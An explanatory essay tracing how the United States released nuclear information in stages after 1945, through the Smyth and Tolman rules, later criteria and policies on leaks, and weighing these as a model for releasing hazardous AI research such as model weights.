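# Staged declassification of nuclear science as a model for releasing hazardous AI research

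## What does it mean to release dangerous knowledge in stages?

Staged declassification is the release of secret government information in steps, starting with the less dangerous parts. The United States has released its nuclear knowledge this way since 1945. Officials declassified basic physics and chemistry early, then the technology of civilian power stations, and much later some of their information on weapons and on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium used in bombs, though much of that information remains secret. Companies and laboratories that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar decision when their research turns up something that could do serious harm if misused, and they have no settled rules for making it.

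### Secrecy by default

Scientists began to keep nuclear secrets before any government asked them to. In 1939 Leo Szilard, a physicist at Columbia University, and several colleagues tried to keep results on uranium fission out of the journals, for fear that Germany would use them to build a bomb. The attempt failed, partly because of poor communication with the leading French group and partly because American physicists disagreed about the need for it. In June 1940 they settled on a procedure for releasing papers in stages, which Arvin Quist describes in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter of his account of US security classification. A committee under the physicist Gregory Breit read papers on fission before publication and sent the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. The journals would eventually print those papers under their original dates, so that the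 authors kept their claim to priority.

The Manhattan Project, the wartime Army programme that built the first atomic bombs, put all of nuclear science under military secrecy. After the war, Congress had to decide how much of that secrecy to keep. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft bill would have left basic nuclear science free and restricted only the related technical information. Legislators found the two hard to separate, and the Atomic Energy Act that became law on 1 August 1946 controlled both.

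Congress created a separate legal category, Restricted Data, for information on nuclear weapons, the production of fissile material and the use of that material to produce energy, except for anything the responsible agency has declassified. That agency was at first the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body, and has been the Department of Energy since 1977. Restricted Data is unusual because it is "born classified", meaning secret from the moment it exists until an official decides to release it, whereas other national-security information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. It need not belong to the government, so a physicist working alone without federal money can produce it. According to Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021), the government had last classified privately generated nuclear information in 2001. Quist, writing around 2002, calls the 1946 Act and its 1954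 successor the only US statutes that set up a programme to restrict the spread of information.

The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), a regulation that took effect in January 2019, slightly relaxes the default of secrecy. New information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is still treated as such until the Department's director of classification rules on it, but the director may not classify it if there is significant doubt that it needs to be classified. Only the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary can classify privately generated information, and they must do so in writing.

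### Facts, documents and objects

Declassification is an official decision that a piece of information may be published. Somewhat confusingly, the Department of Energy also uses the word for a decision that a particular document or object no longer contains or reveals anything secret. Its catalogue of past releases, *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* (2002), distinguishes information, which is facts, data or knowledge, from the documents that convey it. Once officials declassify a fact, it may be published. But a report containing that fact may hold a dozen others that are still secret, and nobody can release the report until a reviewer has deleted them. One decision can therefore allow the release of many documents or hardly any.

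Physical objects can reveal secrets too, but they have no text to delete. Someone who measures a weapon component may learn how it works. In 2000, US officials took part in a demonstration at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, showing how to measure material from classified components without revealing the design. The Department of Energy's *Annual Report on the Restricted Data Program* (2001) lists the demonstration among the year's tasks.

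Reviewers work from classification guides, which list topic by topic what is secret and what they may release, rather than judging each page from first principles. Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* reports about 50 guides at headquarters and about 800 local ones in the mid-1990s, with thousands of topics among them.

A decision to declassify often changed nothing the public could see. Officials conceded in the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* (2001), the previous edition of the catalogue, that for the most part only classification officers had heard about such decisions. Specialists who happened to learn of a decision published papers and spoke at meetings. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that many records stay closed because reviewers have looked at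 only a small fraction of them (D'Agostino 2021).

### The timetable, 1953 to 1993

Quist reports the Department of Energy's mid-1990s estimates of how much nuclear information the department and its predecessors had declassified in each field, and by when.

| Field | Share declassified | By |
|---|---|---|
| Basic science | 100% | 1953 |
| Civilian nuclear power | 100% | 1959 |
| Uranium isotope separation (enrichment) | about 50% | 1989 |
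| Nuclear-weapon technology | about 50% | 1993 |

The order is more reliable than the percentages. Information has no obvious unit, so counting guide topics, documents or pages would each give a different percentage. The dates also look too neat. The Department of Energy wrote in its annual report for 2000 that the emphasis was on basic science through the mid-1950s and on commercial applications in the late 1950s and the 1960s, so releases for industry evidently continued after 1959. But the general picture is consistent with Quist's own chronology, in which weapons, isotope separation and naval propulsion were the only programmes with much still classified by the end of 1972.

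Nobody planned this timetable. A committee of scientists under Richard Tolman wrote the first release policy in 1945, but the Department of Energy later described what followed as mainly a series of ad hoc decisions, each made to meet some operational need of the weapons complex. Officials compiled the four dates afterwards. The dates don't provide a rule that another field could copy, so anyone who wants to learn from them has to look at the reasons officials gave for each release.

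Declassification also happened in stages within a single subject. The American controlled-fusion programme was an attempt to generate power from the kind of reaction that drives a hydrogen bomb. In 1955 the only declassified information about it was that the government was interested in the subject and where the work was being done. Four years later, according to the Department of Energy, all information about the programme was open.

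### What an AI developer can release

An AI developer with a dangerous result can decide separately whether to release each of the following:

- The fact that a capability exists. The developer announces that a model can do something and explains nothing further.
- The method. This is the research paper, in more or less detail, and perhaps the computer code and the training data.
- Hosted access. The developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets people send it requests. It can watch how they use the model, refuse some requests and cut off a user.
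- The model weights. These are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever has a copy and enough computing power can run and alter the model. If anyone may download them, the result is an open-weight model.
- Safety findings. Among these are alignment findings, research results on whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers intend, or on how to detect or correct failures to do so.

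Even the first item can matter a great deal. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told a House committee in October 1945 that the bomb's success had revealed more to the world's physicists than anything else could. Quist quotes him as saying that his own side had spent almost two billion dollars and about three years without knowing whether the bomb would work.

Staged release means publishing a result or a model in steps, by time, audience or level of detail. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, divide the options similarly, into what a developer releases, when, and to whom. Their example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications", then released it that November after releasing smaller versions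 in the intervening months. Some researchers supported the decision, while others called it futile or a way to create hype. Whittlestone and Ovadya also point out that AI researchers rarely chose the most open option even then. Few consistently published a system that others could run, and many left out data or code needed for a straightforward replication, often for practical or commercial reasons.

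The nuclear distinction between information, documents and objects carries over to most of this list. A method is information and a paper is a document, and an editor can cut a sensitive passage from a paper much as a reviewer deletes a secret from a report. Weights fit less well because they are both a file that anyone can copy, like a document, and the working product. Wellerstein similarly argued in his interview with D'Agostino that written information alone is rarely enough to make a nuclear weapon, because the builder also needs practised skill and a huge industrial effort, whereas the code of a computer virus is already the finished technology. A large model still needs expensive computers to run, so the parallel with a virus is not exact, but weights are much closer to a virus than to a page of reactor physics.

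Developers now make most of these choices themselves. In this they resemble the physicists of 1940 more than the Atomic Energy Commission, since no law makes AI research secret from the moment it exists. In 2019 Google said that it reviewed its research for possible abuse before sharing it, considering factors such as the scale of benefit against harm and whether the work was unique. Whittlestone and Ovadya saw a danger in this kind of self-review, because a laboratory could use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping its advances to itself. They wanted established processes and institutions to govern the decision. Their worry also applies to nuclear officials, whose rules now forbid them to classify information to restrain competition or spare an agency embarrassment.

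### Three tests and a principle

Whittlestone and Ovadya list five things the AI field has to work out about releasing research: which kinds of release are possible, under what circumstances to use each, how to decide, who should take part, and who should manage and pay for the process. Nuclear history is relevant to all five, but the written tests for releasing nuclear information are most directly relevant to the second.

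One practical reason for written tests is that case-by-case judgement can lead officials to keep too many secrets. Wellerstein described to D’Agostino an official deciding whether to release a single technical fact. Publication might help some work in solid-state physics but, in the worst case, might also help a hostile state or a terrorist group towards a weapon. Waiting a couple of years does little harm, so the official waits. Wellerstein did not think this was bad logic in any one case, but repeated over decades it produced what he called an "incredibly swollen collection of secrets", most of them probably unimportant. Officials have further reason for caution because release cannot be undone. An AI company faces other pressures, since it may earn money by putting a model on the market and may also profit from keeping a method to itself, and there is no reason to expect its unaided judgement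 to lean the same way as an official's.

Three tests recur in the nuclear rules. The spread test is whether people outside the group that holds the information already know it or could easily work it out. The military-value test is whether the information would still help an adversary build, improve or counter a weapon. The commercial-need test is whether industry needs the information enough to justify the risk of releasing it. The answers can change as rivals learn, weapons age and industries grow, so the tests might help in deciding when to publish as well as whether to.

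The 2018 regulation includes criteria similar to all three. The Department of Energy requires its director of classification to consider whether information is so widely known that keeping it secret would cast doubt on the whole classification system. The director must also consider whether publication would help adversaries or terrorists, and whether it would benefit the public, including through education and economic growth. That last criterion is much broader than industry's needs. The regulation has seven criteria and no formula for weighing them against each other, so someone must still judge what to do with a fact that is partly known abroad, somewhat useful to an enemy and valuable to a manufacturer.

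The disagreement over GPT-2 was partly about the spread test, although the participants didn't call it that. Whittlestone and Ovadya describe the sceptical view that withholding is pointless because a sufficiently motivated group will build and release the same thing anyway. They contrast this with experience in computer security, where a delay can be worthwhile if defenders use the time to prepare.

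The principle of high fences around narrow areas is to guard a few sharply defined subjects very strictly and release the rest. A National Research Council committee urged the Department of Energy to adopt it in 1995. It suits a field in which, as Secrecy News put it, secrets are not all "equally important or equally in demand". To apply it to AI, someone would have to choose the few subjects to guard and define where each one ends. Congress tried a cruder version of this task in 1946, when it had only to separate basic science from technical information, and gave up.

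## What rules did the first nuclear reviewers write?

The first written rules for releasing nuclear information predate the Atomic Energy Act. The Manhattan Project's leaders needed them for a book about the project. In March 1944 they asked Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist and project consultant, to write a general account of the work that the government might publish once the bomb was no longer a secret. The War Department released the account, which became known as the Smyth Report, on 11 August 1945, two days after the bombing of Nagasaki.

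The leaders had two reasons for publishing anything, as Smyth recalled in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962). Some wanted people to understand how much the bomb had changed world politics. Others, who were responsible for secrecy, wanted an official limit on what anybody could say, because they thought so many people had worked on such a spectacular discovery that some of it was bound to come out. Groves set that limit in his foreword, where he told readers not to ask for more and warned of penalties under the Espionage Act, according to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a history page from the Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information.

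### The test of the 15 scientists

Smyth and Richard Tolman, one of Groves's scientific advisers, drew up rules for what the report could include. Quist quotes them in full. Slightly shortened, they are:

- I. (A) The information is important to a reasonable understanding of the project as a whole, or (B) it is of true scientific interest and likely to help American scientists; *and*
- II. (A) competent scientists already generally know it, or (B) they could deduce or guess it from what they know, plus the fact that the project succeeded; *or*
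- III. (A) it has no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs, or (B) a small group of competent scientists could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory in a year or less. The group could have 15 members, at most five of them senior.

Under the rules in Smyth's orders, his report could include nothing about the actual construction of a bomb. Tolman checked the final draft against those orders paragraph by paragraph.

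The 15-scientist test measured how much work a secret would save a rival. If a rival could find a fact with 15 people, university equipment and a year, publishing it would save at most 15 person-years, two-thirds of them by junior staff. The limit to a college laboratory mattered as much as the limit on staff, because it ruled out releasing anything that took a factory to learn. In April 1945 Smyth wrote to Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, that Groves wanted the metallurgy and much of the chemistry left out because an average scientist could not get the materials for such work. Smyth added that he was not entirely clear how to apply this criterion.

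The test has at least two weaknesses. People who know an answer tend to underestimate how long others would need to find it, and in 1945 the only people who could make the estimate already knew the answers. Smyth and Tolman also wrote the test to judge one item at a time. Twenty facts might each take a small group a year to find, and publishing all twenty would save a rival much more than a year.

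In 1962, Smyth thought that publication had been right, though he was judging his own report. He saw the decision as a balance between public understanding and how quickly other countries might build weapons, and he doubted that a delay of a few months, or even a year or two, would have mattered much. Lewis Strauss, one of the first members of the Atomic Energy Commission, had called the report a serious breach of security in 1947.

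### "And" or "or"?

Quist writes that an item had to satisfy at least one requirement in each of the three categories, and he says the same in *Declassifying Classified Information*, a chapter from the early 1990s. But the rule he quotes has "or" between the second and third categories, which would mean that an item had to satisfy the first category and either the second or the third.

The two versions give different results for two kinds of information. One is a laboratory technique, invented by project scientists and unrelated to bombs, that no outsider knew or could guess. It fails the second category but passes the third, so Quist's version keeps it secret and the quoted wording allows its release. The other is information about bomb production that outsiders could guess but could not confirm without a factory. It passes the second category but fails the third, so again only the quoted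 wording allows its release.

The quoted wording is probably the correct one. On Quist's version, an item would already have to be known or guessable, so the 15-scientist test would rarely affect the decision, because 15 competent scientists can usually find within a year what their colleagues already know or can guess. The report's contents also fit the quoted wording better. Smyth recalled that physicists had understood the principles of all the uranium-separation processes before the American project began. After the bomb worked, they could guess that at least one of those processes worked on an industrial scale. Nobody could have established that in a college laboratory, and it clearly had a bearing on bombs, yet the report described the separation work in general terms.

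Neither argument is conclusive, since Smyth and Tolman may have written a redundant rule or applied a strict one loosely. But anyone who wanted to copy the rule would have to choose between the two versions. Under Quist's, an organisation may publish only what outsiders already know or could guess, while under the quoted wording it may publish a result that nobody else has if the result is harmless or easy to rediscover.

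### The Tolman Committee

After the Smyth Report, the project's scientists still wanted more openness, and its contractors still wanted the Army to declassify reports on their wartime work. On 2 November 1945 Groves appointed Tolman to chair a Committee on Declassification with six other scientists, including Oppenheimer, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. The committee met for two days in Pasadena and sent Groves its first report on 17 November.

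John Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who later reviewed weapons documents under the committee's system, called that report the foundation of declassification policy in *Physics Today* in November 1950. He quoted it at length, although the committee's reports stayed classified until the 1970s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tolman Reports on Declassification Now Online*.

The committee did not believe that concealing scientific information could "in any long term" contribute to national security. It accepted that there were probably good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years. But it thought the same control would "weaken us disastrously for the future", perhaps twenty years on, because by then both welfare and defence would depend on free and open development of science. Manley linked this view to the war, when the members had been under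 terrific pressure to fill gaps in scientific knowledge. On the committee's reasoning, whether to keep something secret depends partly on when the danger is expected to come.

The committee listed eight reasons for releasing an item. Six concerned progress that release might bring in general science, general technology, military and nonmilitary nuclear science, and military and nonmilitary nuclear technology. The other two were that the information was already substantially known outside the project, and that outsiders could readily obtain it by theory or minor experimentation. The committee listed three reasons against release: it might jeopardise American military security, weaken the American position in international discussions, or jeopardise the government's patents.

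The committee counted military progress as a reason for release, evidently because it thought that weapons scientists, too, work better when they can read what others have found. The last two positive criteria amount to a spread test, and the first negative one to a military-value test. The list has no separate commercial-need test, but the committee did consider industry's needs. It recommended releasing fluorine chemistry immediately because of its great importance to industry, and in December 1945 it met representatives of 12 corporations to hear what they wanted declassified.

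The committee considered and rejected two further criteria. One would have favored release if the information could not be kept secret, and the other would have counted against release if publication would deny some workers fair credit. The committee assigned no weights to the remaining criteria. It expected their relative importance to change with reviewers' experience, advances in general knowledge and technology, and developments in the international situation and government policy.

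To make the criteria usable, the committee sorted information into three classes:

- Class I, for immediate release: basic science with little direct application to producing fissile material or to military use.
- Class II, for later release: information valuable to science or to peaceful nuclear energy that also has a direct bearing on production or military use. The date would depend on how probable and how near war seemed.
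- Class III, not yet for release: information with immediate military application and little use to science or industry. Its release would have to wait for a real reduction in the threat of atomic warfare. The committee also put stockpile and output figures here, in order to leave military policy to the President and Congress.

When the arguments were fairly evenly balanced, the information went into Class II and stayed secret for the time being.

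### One substance in three classes

The committee listed a dozen or so "classified substances", including most of the heaviest elements and some other materials particularly important to the project. It considered the chemistry, metallurgy, physics, nuclear physics and technology of each one separately, rather than assigning the whole substance to a class.

For a typical substance on the list, the chemistry, metallurgy and ordinary physics went into Class I. Most of its nuclear characteristics went into Class II, as did the theory and operation of production units. Production data, key technological achievements and the quantity in stock went into Class III.

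Suppose a project chemist wanted to publish a paper on the compounds the substance forms. The paper would belong in Class I because it would advance general science and have little direct application to weapons. If it included a measured nuclear property, that measurement might have to wait until war looked less likely. If the chemist thanked a supplier and mentioned the size of the national stock, a reviewer would have to delete the figure before publication.

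The Smyth rules and the Tolman classes could lead to opposite results. In April 1945 Groves wanted the metallurgical work kept out of the Smyth Report because outsiders lacked the materials to repeat it. Seven months later the Tolman committee put the metallurgy of most of these materials in the class for immediate release, since it had little direct application to production or weapons. Groves's decision depended on how hard the information was to discover, and the committee's on how much it would help someone make a bomb.

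Reviewers still had hard cases that neither the criteria nor the classes settled, and Manley describes several:

- Precision. A nuclear constant might have been known before the project to within ten percent. Should a project value good to two percent be secret?
- Association. A measurement might look like scientific curiosity if it came from a university, but reveal a line of weapons research if it came from a project laboratory. Others replied that a competent rival would see its value anyway.
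- Compilation. Some reviewers thought that collecting released facts in one volume did more harm than publishing them separately. Manley's answer was that a reasonably active competitor would be willing to make the compilation himself.
- Intermediate steps. A series of harmless results might lead to a secret one. How far back along the series should secrecy begin?

On the last of these, reviewers mostly agreed about a "central core" of secrets but differed on how wide the "buffer area" around it should be. Manley concluded that no single person could know enough to judge all these matters.

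### From laboratory to publication

Groves and President Truman approved the committee's proposals in March 1946, and the first declassification guide is dated 30 March. A manual of procedure followed on 1 May. Each technical document then went through three steps:

1. The director responsible for the organisation that had produced it decided whether it could be declassified, and whether publication would harm the government's patent position.
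2. A Responsible Reviewer, a scientist with expertise in the field, checked it independently against the guide.
3. The Manhattan District's declassification office at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made the final decision on documents that both of them had approved.

If the director and the reviewer disagreed, a Senior Responsible Reviewer decided. Groves appointed four of them, one for reactors, one for each of two methods of separating uranium, and one for weapons.

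The guides were secret, so outside scientists could not look up what was forbidden. Manley thought this was partly unavoidable, since an accurate definition of a secret reveals some of it. The Army issued six guides and gave directors and reviewers only the ones they needed, because the committee had warned that a complete guide would give its reader an overall picture of the project.

The committee also wanted the central office to make sure that reviewers worked promptly and that suitable material in every field was released as completely as possible. In its second report, of January 1946, it recommended that the office take the initiative and require directors to submit releasable material of value to science or industry. It also asked that papers intended for publication or industrial use take priority over miscellaneous old files.

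At first the Army blocked publication of anything the guide did not specifically list as unclassified. Several scientists complained to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the District Engineer, that the committee had meant the guide as broad guidance and had intended reviewers to judge the details. The Army soon accepted their view. The dispute mattered for research because new results often have no entry in a guide. The Army's reading kept such results secret until someone amended the guide, whereas the scientists' reading allowed an expert to release them.

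The four Senior Responsible Reviewers first met as a committee in August 1946 and went further than Tolman's group. They told Groves that facts of nature could not be kept classified for long, and that trying to do so even for a year or two was bad for the national welfare.

By the end of 1946 the system had declassified about 500 documents. Many scientists outside the project dismissed this as insignificant, according to OSTI, although the reviewers had also spent much of their time studying the technical categories and preparing detailed guides. In 1947, under the new Atomic Energy Commission, about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed roughly 1,200 documents and recommended declassifying more than 1,000. Directors had already chosen which documents to submit, so this high rate is weak evidence of how much of the whole archive was harmless. But it suggests that the criteria were not the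 main obstacle for documents that reached a reviewer, and that more of the delay came from the time needed to find and read each one.

The Tolman Committee's second report recommended releasing a few carefully selected fields in full, but the 1946 procedure reviewed documents one by one. Manley blamed this on a "panicky attitude" after the war, when many people wanted complete secrecy for anything remotely connected with the atom. The Commission first officially recognised unclassified areas of research in September 1948. After that, laboratory heads could release papers in those areas without sending them to the central office. Manley wrote that some science could now be "born declassified". In 1949 the Commission declassified 1,250 papers, 60 percent of which bypassed the central office.

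The system was much worse at handling information that mattered to public policy. A technical paper had a fairly definite route to a decision, but a general article on the hydrogen bomb by a project employee did not, even if its author had carefully avoided secrets. Manley imagined such an article passing through as many as ten staff offices and divisions, the commissioners, a congressional committee, the Defense and State Departments and, if no one had stopped it by then, the President. The Tolman Committee had left the release of stockpile figures to political leaders without setting out how they would decide, and in 1950 the procedure was still unclear.

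### The criteria since 1950

Later officials kept the basic method of setting the benefits of release against the harm, but they kept rewriting the list of things to consider. *Declassifying Classified Information* collects the lists up to 1992. The current one is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, at 10 CFR 1045.70. (RD is Restricted Data, and the other two are related categories for the military use of weapons and for foreign nuclear programmes.)

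| List | Do others know it, or could they find it? | Harm from release | Benefit from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolman, 1945 | Known outside the project; easy to obtain by theory or minor experiment | Military security; international position; patents | Progress in science and technology, military and civilian |
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1950 | No separate criterion | Value to hostile interests | Progress of US programmes; accountability to the public |
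| Atomic Energy Commission, 1974 | Published state of the art; effort needed to develop it; feasibility of protecting it | Help to other nations' nuclear capability | Value to US programmes; less interference with progress and deliveries |
| Department of Energy, 1987 | Published or leaked; easy to duplicate | National security, allowing for technical progress; negotiating position | US programmes; public discussion; credibility of classification |
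| Department of Energy, 1990 (one addition in 1992) | Published state of the art; time and money needed to acquire it | Help with weapons or fissile material; foreign relations; from 1992, help in countering US capabilities | US programmes, including commercial potential; lower costs; credibility |
| 10 CFR 1045.70, today | So widely known or apparent that secrecy would damage the credibility of classification | Countermeasures; adversaries' nuclear capability; terrorism; foreign relations | Public welfare, including education and economic growth; cheaper or better-accepted government programmes |

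The 1950 policy was the simplest to apply. It kept weapons information secret, freed basic science unless it was directly related to weapons, and barred the exchange of industrial information with other countries until the world had international control of atomic energy. For everything else, officials had to decide whether release would help the American programme more than a potential enemy's. Congress relaxed the legal standard as well. Under the 1946 Act, the Commission could publish information only "without adversely affecting" the common defence and security, but from 1954 it could publish "without undue risk" to them.

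None of the later lists sets a standard as exact as the figure of 15 scientists. Tolman's committee had already replaced that figure with "minor experimentation", and later officials considered effort, cost or ease of duplication without setting a threshold. Today's seven criteria address the effort of discovery only by considering whether information is "readily apparent to knowledgeable observers". The lack of an exact threshold gives officials more freedom, but two of them could reach different answers about the same fact, and neither could show that the other had misapplied the test.

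Commercial potential first appears by name in the 1990 list, long after officials released information for civilian nuclear power. The written lists are therefore an incomplete guide to what officials considered. Patents are absent from the lists after 1945, and terrorism is the most obvious addition.

Officials also weighed the same considerations differently in different fields. A 1974 Commission report gave separate standards for five areas of information. In one area, the benefit of release to American progress had to clearly outweigh the risk to national defence. In another, advancing American technology mattered more than holding back hostile nations. Any field that adopted the nuclear criteria would need equivalent standards.

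Under the current regulation, the director of classification first checks that no prohibited reason for secrecy applies, then consults lists of subjects presumed secret or open, and only then evaluates the seven criteria. The director may not classify new information if there is significant doubt. This reverses the Tolman Committee's treatment of close cases, which kept Class II items secret until conditions improved. However, the Code of Federal Regulations applies this bar only to an initial decision to classify. It does not apply when a more senior official uses the same seven criteria to decide whether to declassify existing Restricted Data. Information that became secret decades ago can therefore remain so despite doubts that would prevent anyone from classifying it today.

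## When did officials accept that a secret had spread?

Most of the lists of declassification criteria include whether outsiders already have the information. From 1945, officials accepted that a fact could be released because competent scientists already knew it or could easily work it out. They were slower to accept publication by a foreign country as a reason for release, and they have never accepted a leak as sufficient by itself.

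The Tolman Committee had rejected a broader criterion for release, "information that cannot be kept secret". Quist does not give the committee's reasons, but one likely objection is that reviewers would have to predict whether a secret will come out, whereas they can check whether outsiders already know it. Someone who believes that every secret comes out eventually could use the criterion to release anything.

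The Senior Responsible Reviewers' view that facts of nature cannot stay secret for long need not contradict the committee's decision, because it covered only facts of nature. Any competent laboratory can measure those, but not the number of bombs the United States has. The Atomic Energy Commission later restored a weaker form of the rejected criterion by including the feasibility of protecting the information in its 1974 list.

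The Department of Energy's later *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) drew the line more carefully, sorting information into three kinds. Subjective information, such as a military plan or a shipping date, reflects somebody's decision, so an adversary can get it only through spying or a leak. Any skilled investigator can discover scientific information. Technical information, such as a manufacturing process, falls in between, because there may be several ways to get the same result. An adversary might spend heavily and still miss one method for years, or find a different one cheaply. The reviewers therefore warned that estimates of the time and money needed to rediscover a technique can be misleading. The 15-scientist test of 1945 had depended on such an estimate.

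### Known, or easy to work out

Finding out what competent scientists already know takes some effort. FAS's *Can the Information Be Controlled by the Government?*, an early-1990s chapter for classification officers, recommends asking an expert who follows both the journals and the informal talk in a field, since results can circulate for many months before they appear in print. Anything visible from a public road counts as published, as do the visible features of a weapon that the military has deployed or tested in the open.

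Discoveries that an adversary has kept secret are the hardest to establish. A lack of foreign papers proves little in a field that matters to national security, because the other country is probably classifying its results too. The chapter recommends asking the intelligence agencies.

Information is easy to derive if an adversary can get it from simple calculations, a minor experiment or taking apart a product on sale. The main argument for releasing it is that secrecy also slows the country's own developers, which may do more harm than slightly delaying an adversary does good. FAS extends the argument to some discoveries that are more than routine, because when many people are working on the same problem, someone abroad may soon make the same advance.

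It is hard, though, to tell a good deduction from a leak. Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, describes a visit to the United States by seven prominent Indian scientists in January 1945. They apparently realised that the Americans were making nuclear bombs, and they asked to tour the uranium enrichment plant in Tennessee. Alarmed security officers tried to find out who had talked. The visitors, annoyed, replied that they had deduced it, as any technical person might have. If they were right, the project's existence was already easy to deduce while its leaders were keeping it from most of Congress.

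### Published abroad

In its second Declassification Information Bulletin, issued on 20 March 1947, the Atomic Energy Commission barred reviewers from declassifying certain topics on the grounds that they had been released abroad after 30 March 1946, the date of the first declassification guide. A reviewer who found one of those topics in a 1947 British journal would still have had to keep the American version secret.

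Quist reports the rule without giving a reason for it. The Commission may have wanted the United States to keep control of the decision. Britain and Canada held some of the same wartime information, and if foreign publication had automatically declassified an American secret, either government could have ended its secrecy by publishing it.

By 1953 the Commission's director of classification, James Beckerley, held a different view, at least on reactors. He told Congress that as other nations developed reactors and published data on them, it was "pointless" to withhold similar American data. This does not prove a general change of mind, because the bulletin's "certain topics" may not have included reactors. Beckerley's argument also covers only data similar to what foreigners have published. An American laboratory may still hold a much better figure than the rough one a foreign laboratory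 has printed.

A foreign government may also know a secret without publishing it. FAS therefore lists a separate question for classifiers: whether other nations that know the information will control it. The United States made agreements with several countries to do this, including one on the gas centrifuge and some with the Soviet Union. The 1997 reviewers thought such an arrangement could markedly slow less sophisticated countries if every advanced nation kept to it. On this view, an official has to ask who has the secret and who still does not, as well as whether it has spread.

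### Leaks

Officials have been strictest about leaks. The Department of Energy review held as a general principle that unauthorised disclosure "does not necessarily provide a basis for declassification". Under the current rules, in *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)* in the online federal regulations (eCFR), a leak also does not automatically declassify anything, but a senior official must consider whether to declassify the information if the leak is sufficiently authoritative or credible.

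A secret that appears in one obscure report may never reach an adversary, and officials may be able to recall the copies. Defense Department guidance from 1986 required officials to immediately assess the damage from any open publication and to decide whether secrecy still served a purpose.

The courts have largely supported the government. *Declassifying Classified Information* cites a 1986 ruling that information remains classified until someone officially discloses it, however much similar material is public. Information can therefore stay legally secret even when, as one specialist wrote in 1967, "the effect of its classification has been lost." Officials could find it difficult to get anyone to admit that this had happened.

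### Why officials do not comment

Keeping a leaked fact secret can make sense even if people noticed the leak, because they don't know whether it is true. Department of Energy reviewers argued that a leaked or independently discovered fact may best stay classified if releasing it would remove significant uncertainty for even some potential adversaries.

Suppose an adversary has read about three possible ways of solving a problem. Only one works, and each takes two years to test. Trying them in random order takes two attempts on average, or four years. If an official confirms which one is right, the adversary needs only two years, even though the official has added no new idea to the public literature.

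The Manhattan Project's scientists had faced this uncertainty themselves. Harold Urey, who had run much of its research on separating uranium, told a Senate committee in late 1945 that the project had tried many lines of research and discarded many of them. Once the bomb exploded, he said, any foreign country could "move with confidence". Groves had made much the same point to the House.

The Department of Energy's no-comment policy forbids anyone with access to Restricted Data from confirming or expanding on the accuracy or classification of suspected secrets in the open literature. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes an earlier version that also ruled out denials. If officials denied false stories but stayed silent about true ones, their silence would confirm the true ones.

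The department did not let its staff cite an obscure or poorly documented publication as grounds for releasing data that would confirm it. Under the current rules, an employee who copies a suspect passage from an open publication into an official document must have the document reviewed, because an insider's use of a claim may suggest that it is correct. Manley made a similar point in 1950, when he wrote that a scientist's name and position could change the meaning of a piece of information.

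The policy harms public debate because the people who know the most about a published claim cannot correct it, even when it is wrong and harmless. It also makes the spread test harder for outsiders to apply, since they can see that a claim is widely published but cannot learn whether it is true.

### Controlled fusion

In August 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission announced that it had been researching controlled fusion since 1951 under the name Project Sherwood. In January 1958 the United States and Britain approved a joint declassification guide for the subject. Then, just before the second United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy opened in Geneva, the two governments announced there that they were declassifying all their research on controlled fusion.

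Quist dates the announcement to 30 August 1957 and the conference to the following two weeks, but both took place in 1958. His note for the announcement cites the Commission's report for July to December 1958, which has "Second World Conference" in its title. If 1957 were right, the two governments would also have released everything more than four months before they approved a guide to what reviewers could release.

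By then, Soviet scientists had started to talk about their own fusion work. In April 1956 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb programme, lectured on it at Harwell, the British nuclear research centre. By Beckerley's reasoning, there was little point in hiding American results similar to what Kurchatov had described.

However, the lecture cannot fully explain the release. The American and British governments also released results that only their own scientists had, and under the spread test the lecture gave them no reason to publish those. They may have wanted something impressive to show in Geneva, and may have seen little military value in a power source that did not yet work. Quist's chronology gives no reason for the decision and does not mention Soviet work. Foreign openness probably made the release easier, but the evidence does not show that it was decisive.

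Britain and the United States had to release the material jointly, or at least agree on its release, because their programmes overlapped. If Britain had published alone, it would have exposed anything the Americans were still keeping secret on the same topics. The spread test therefore works differently for partners than for rivals, since either partner can make the other's secrecy useless by publishing.

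Some kinds of fusion research remained secret after the announcement. Officials reviewed and revised the classification rules for laser fusion in 1974, and in 1993 the Secretary of Energy was still disclosing what the 1997 report calls "key information about fusion energy." The only kind that the current Code of Federal Regulations presumes to be unclassified is magnetic confinement, in which magnets hold the hot fuel in place.

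### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, who had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees. The government argued that someone could create a secret out of public facts. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the Atomic Energy Act lets the Attorney General seek an injunction against anyone who is "about to" break it.

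The government did not deny that the underlying science was public, but it objected that Morland had brought together concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". With some apprehension, the judge granted a preliminary injunction, which stopped the magazine from publishing Morland's article while the case continued.

A related chapter hosted by FAS expresses the same doubts as Manley about classifying a compilation that an adversary could prepare independently, but adds that officials have often done so. For example, they have sometimes classified a list of unclassified project titles because the list revealed trends in secret research.

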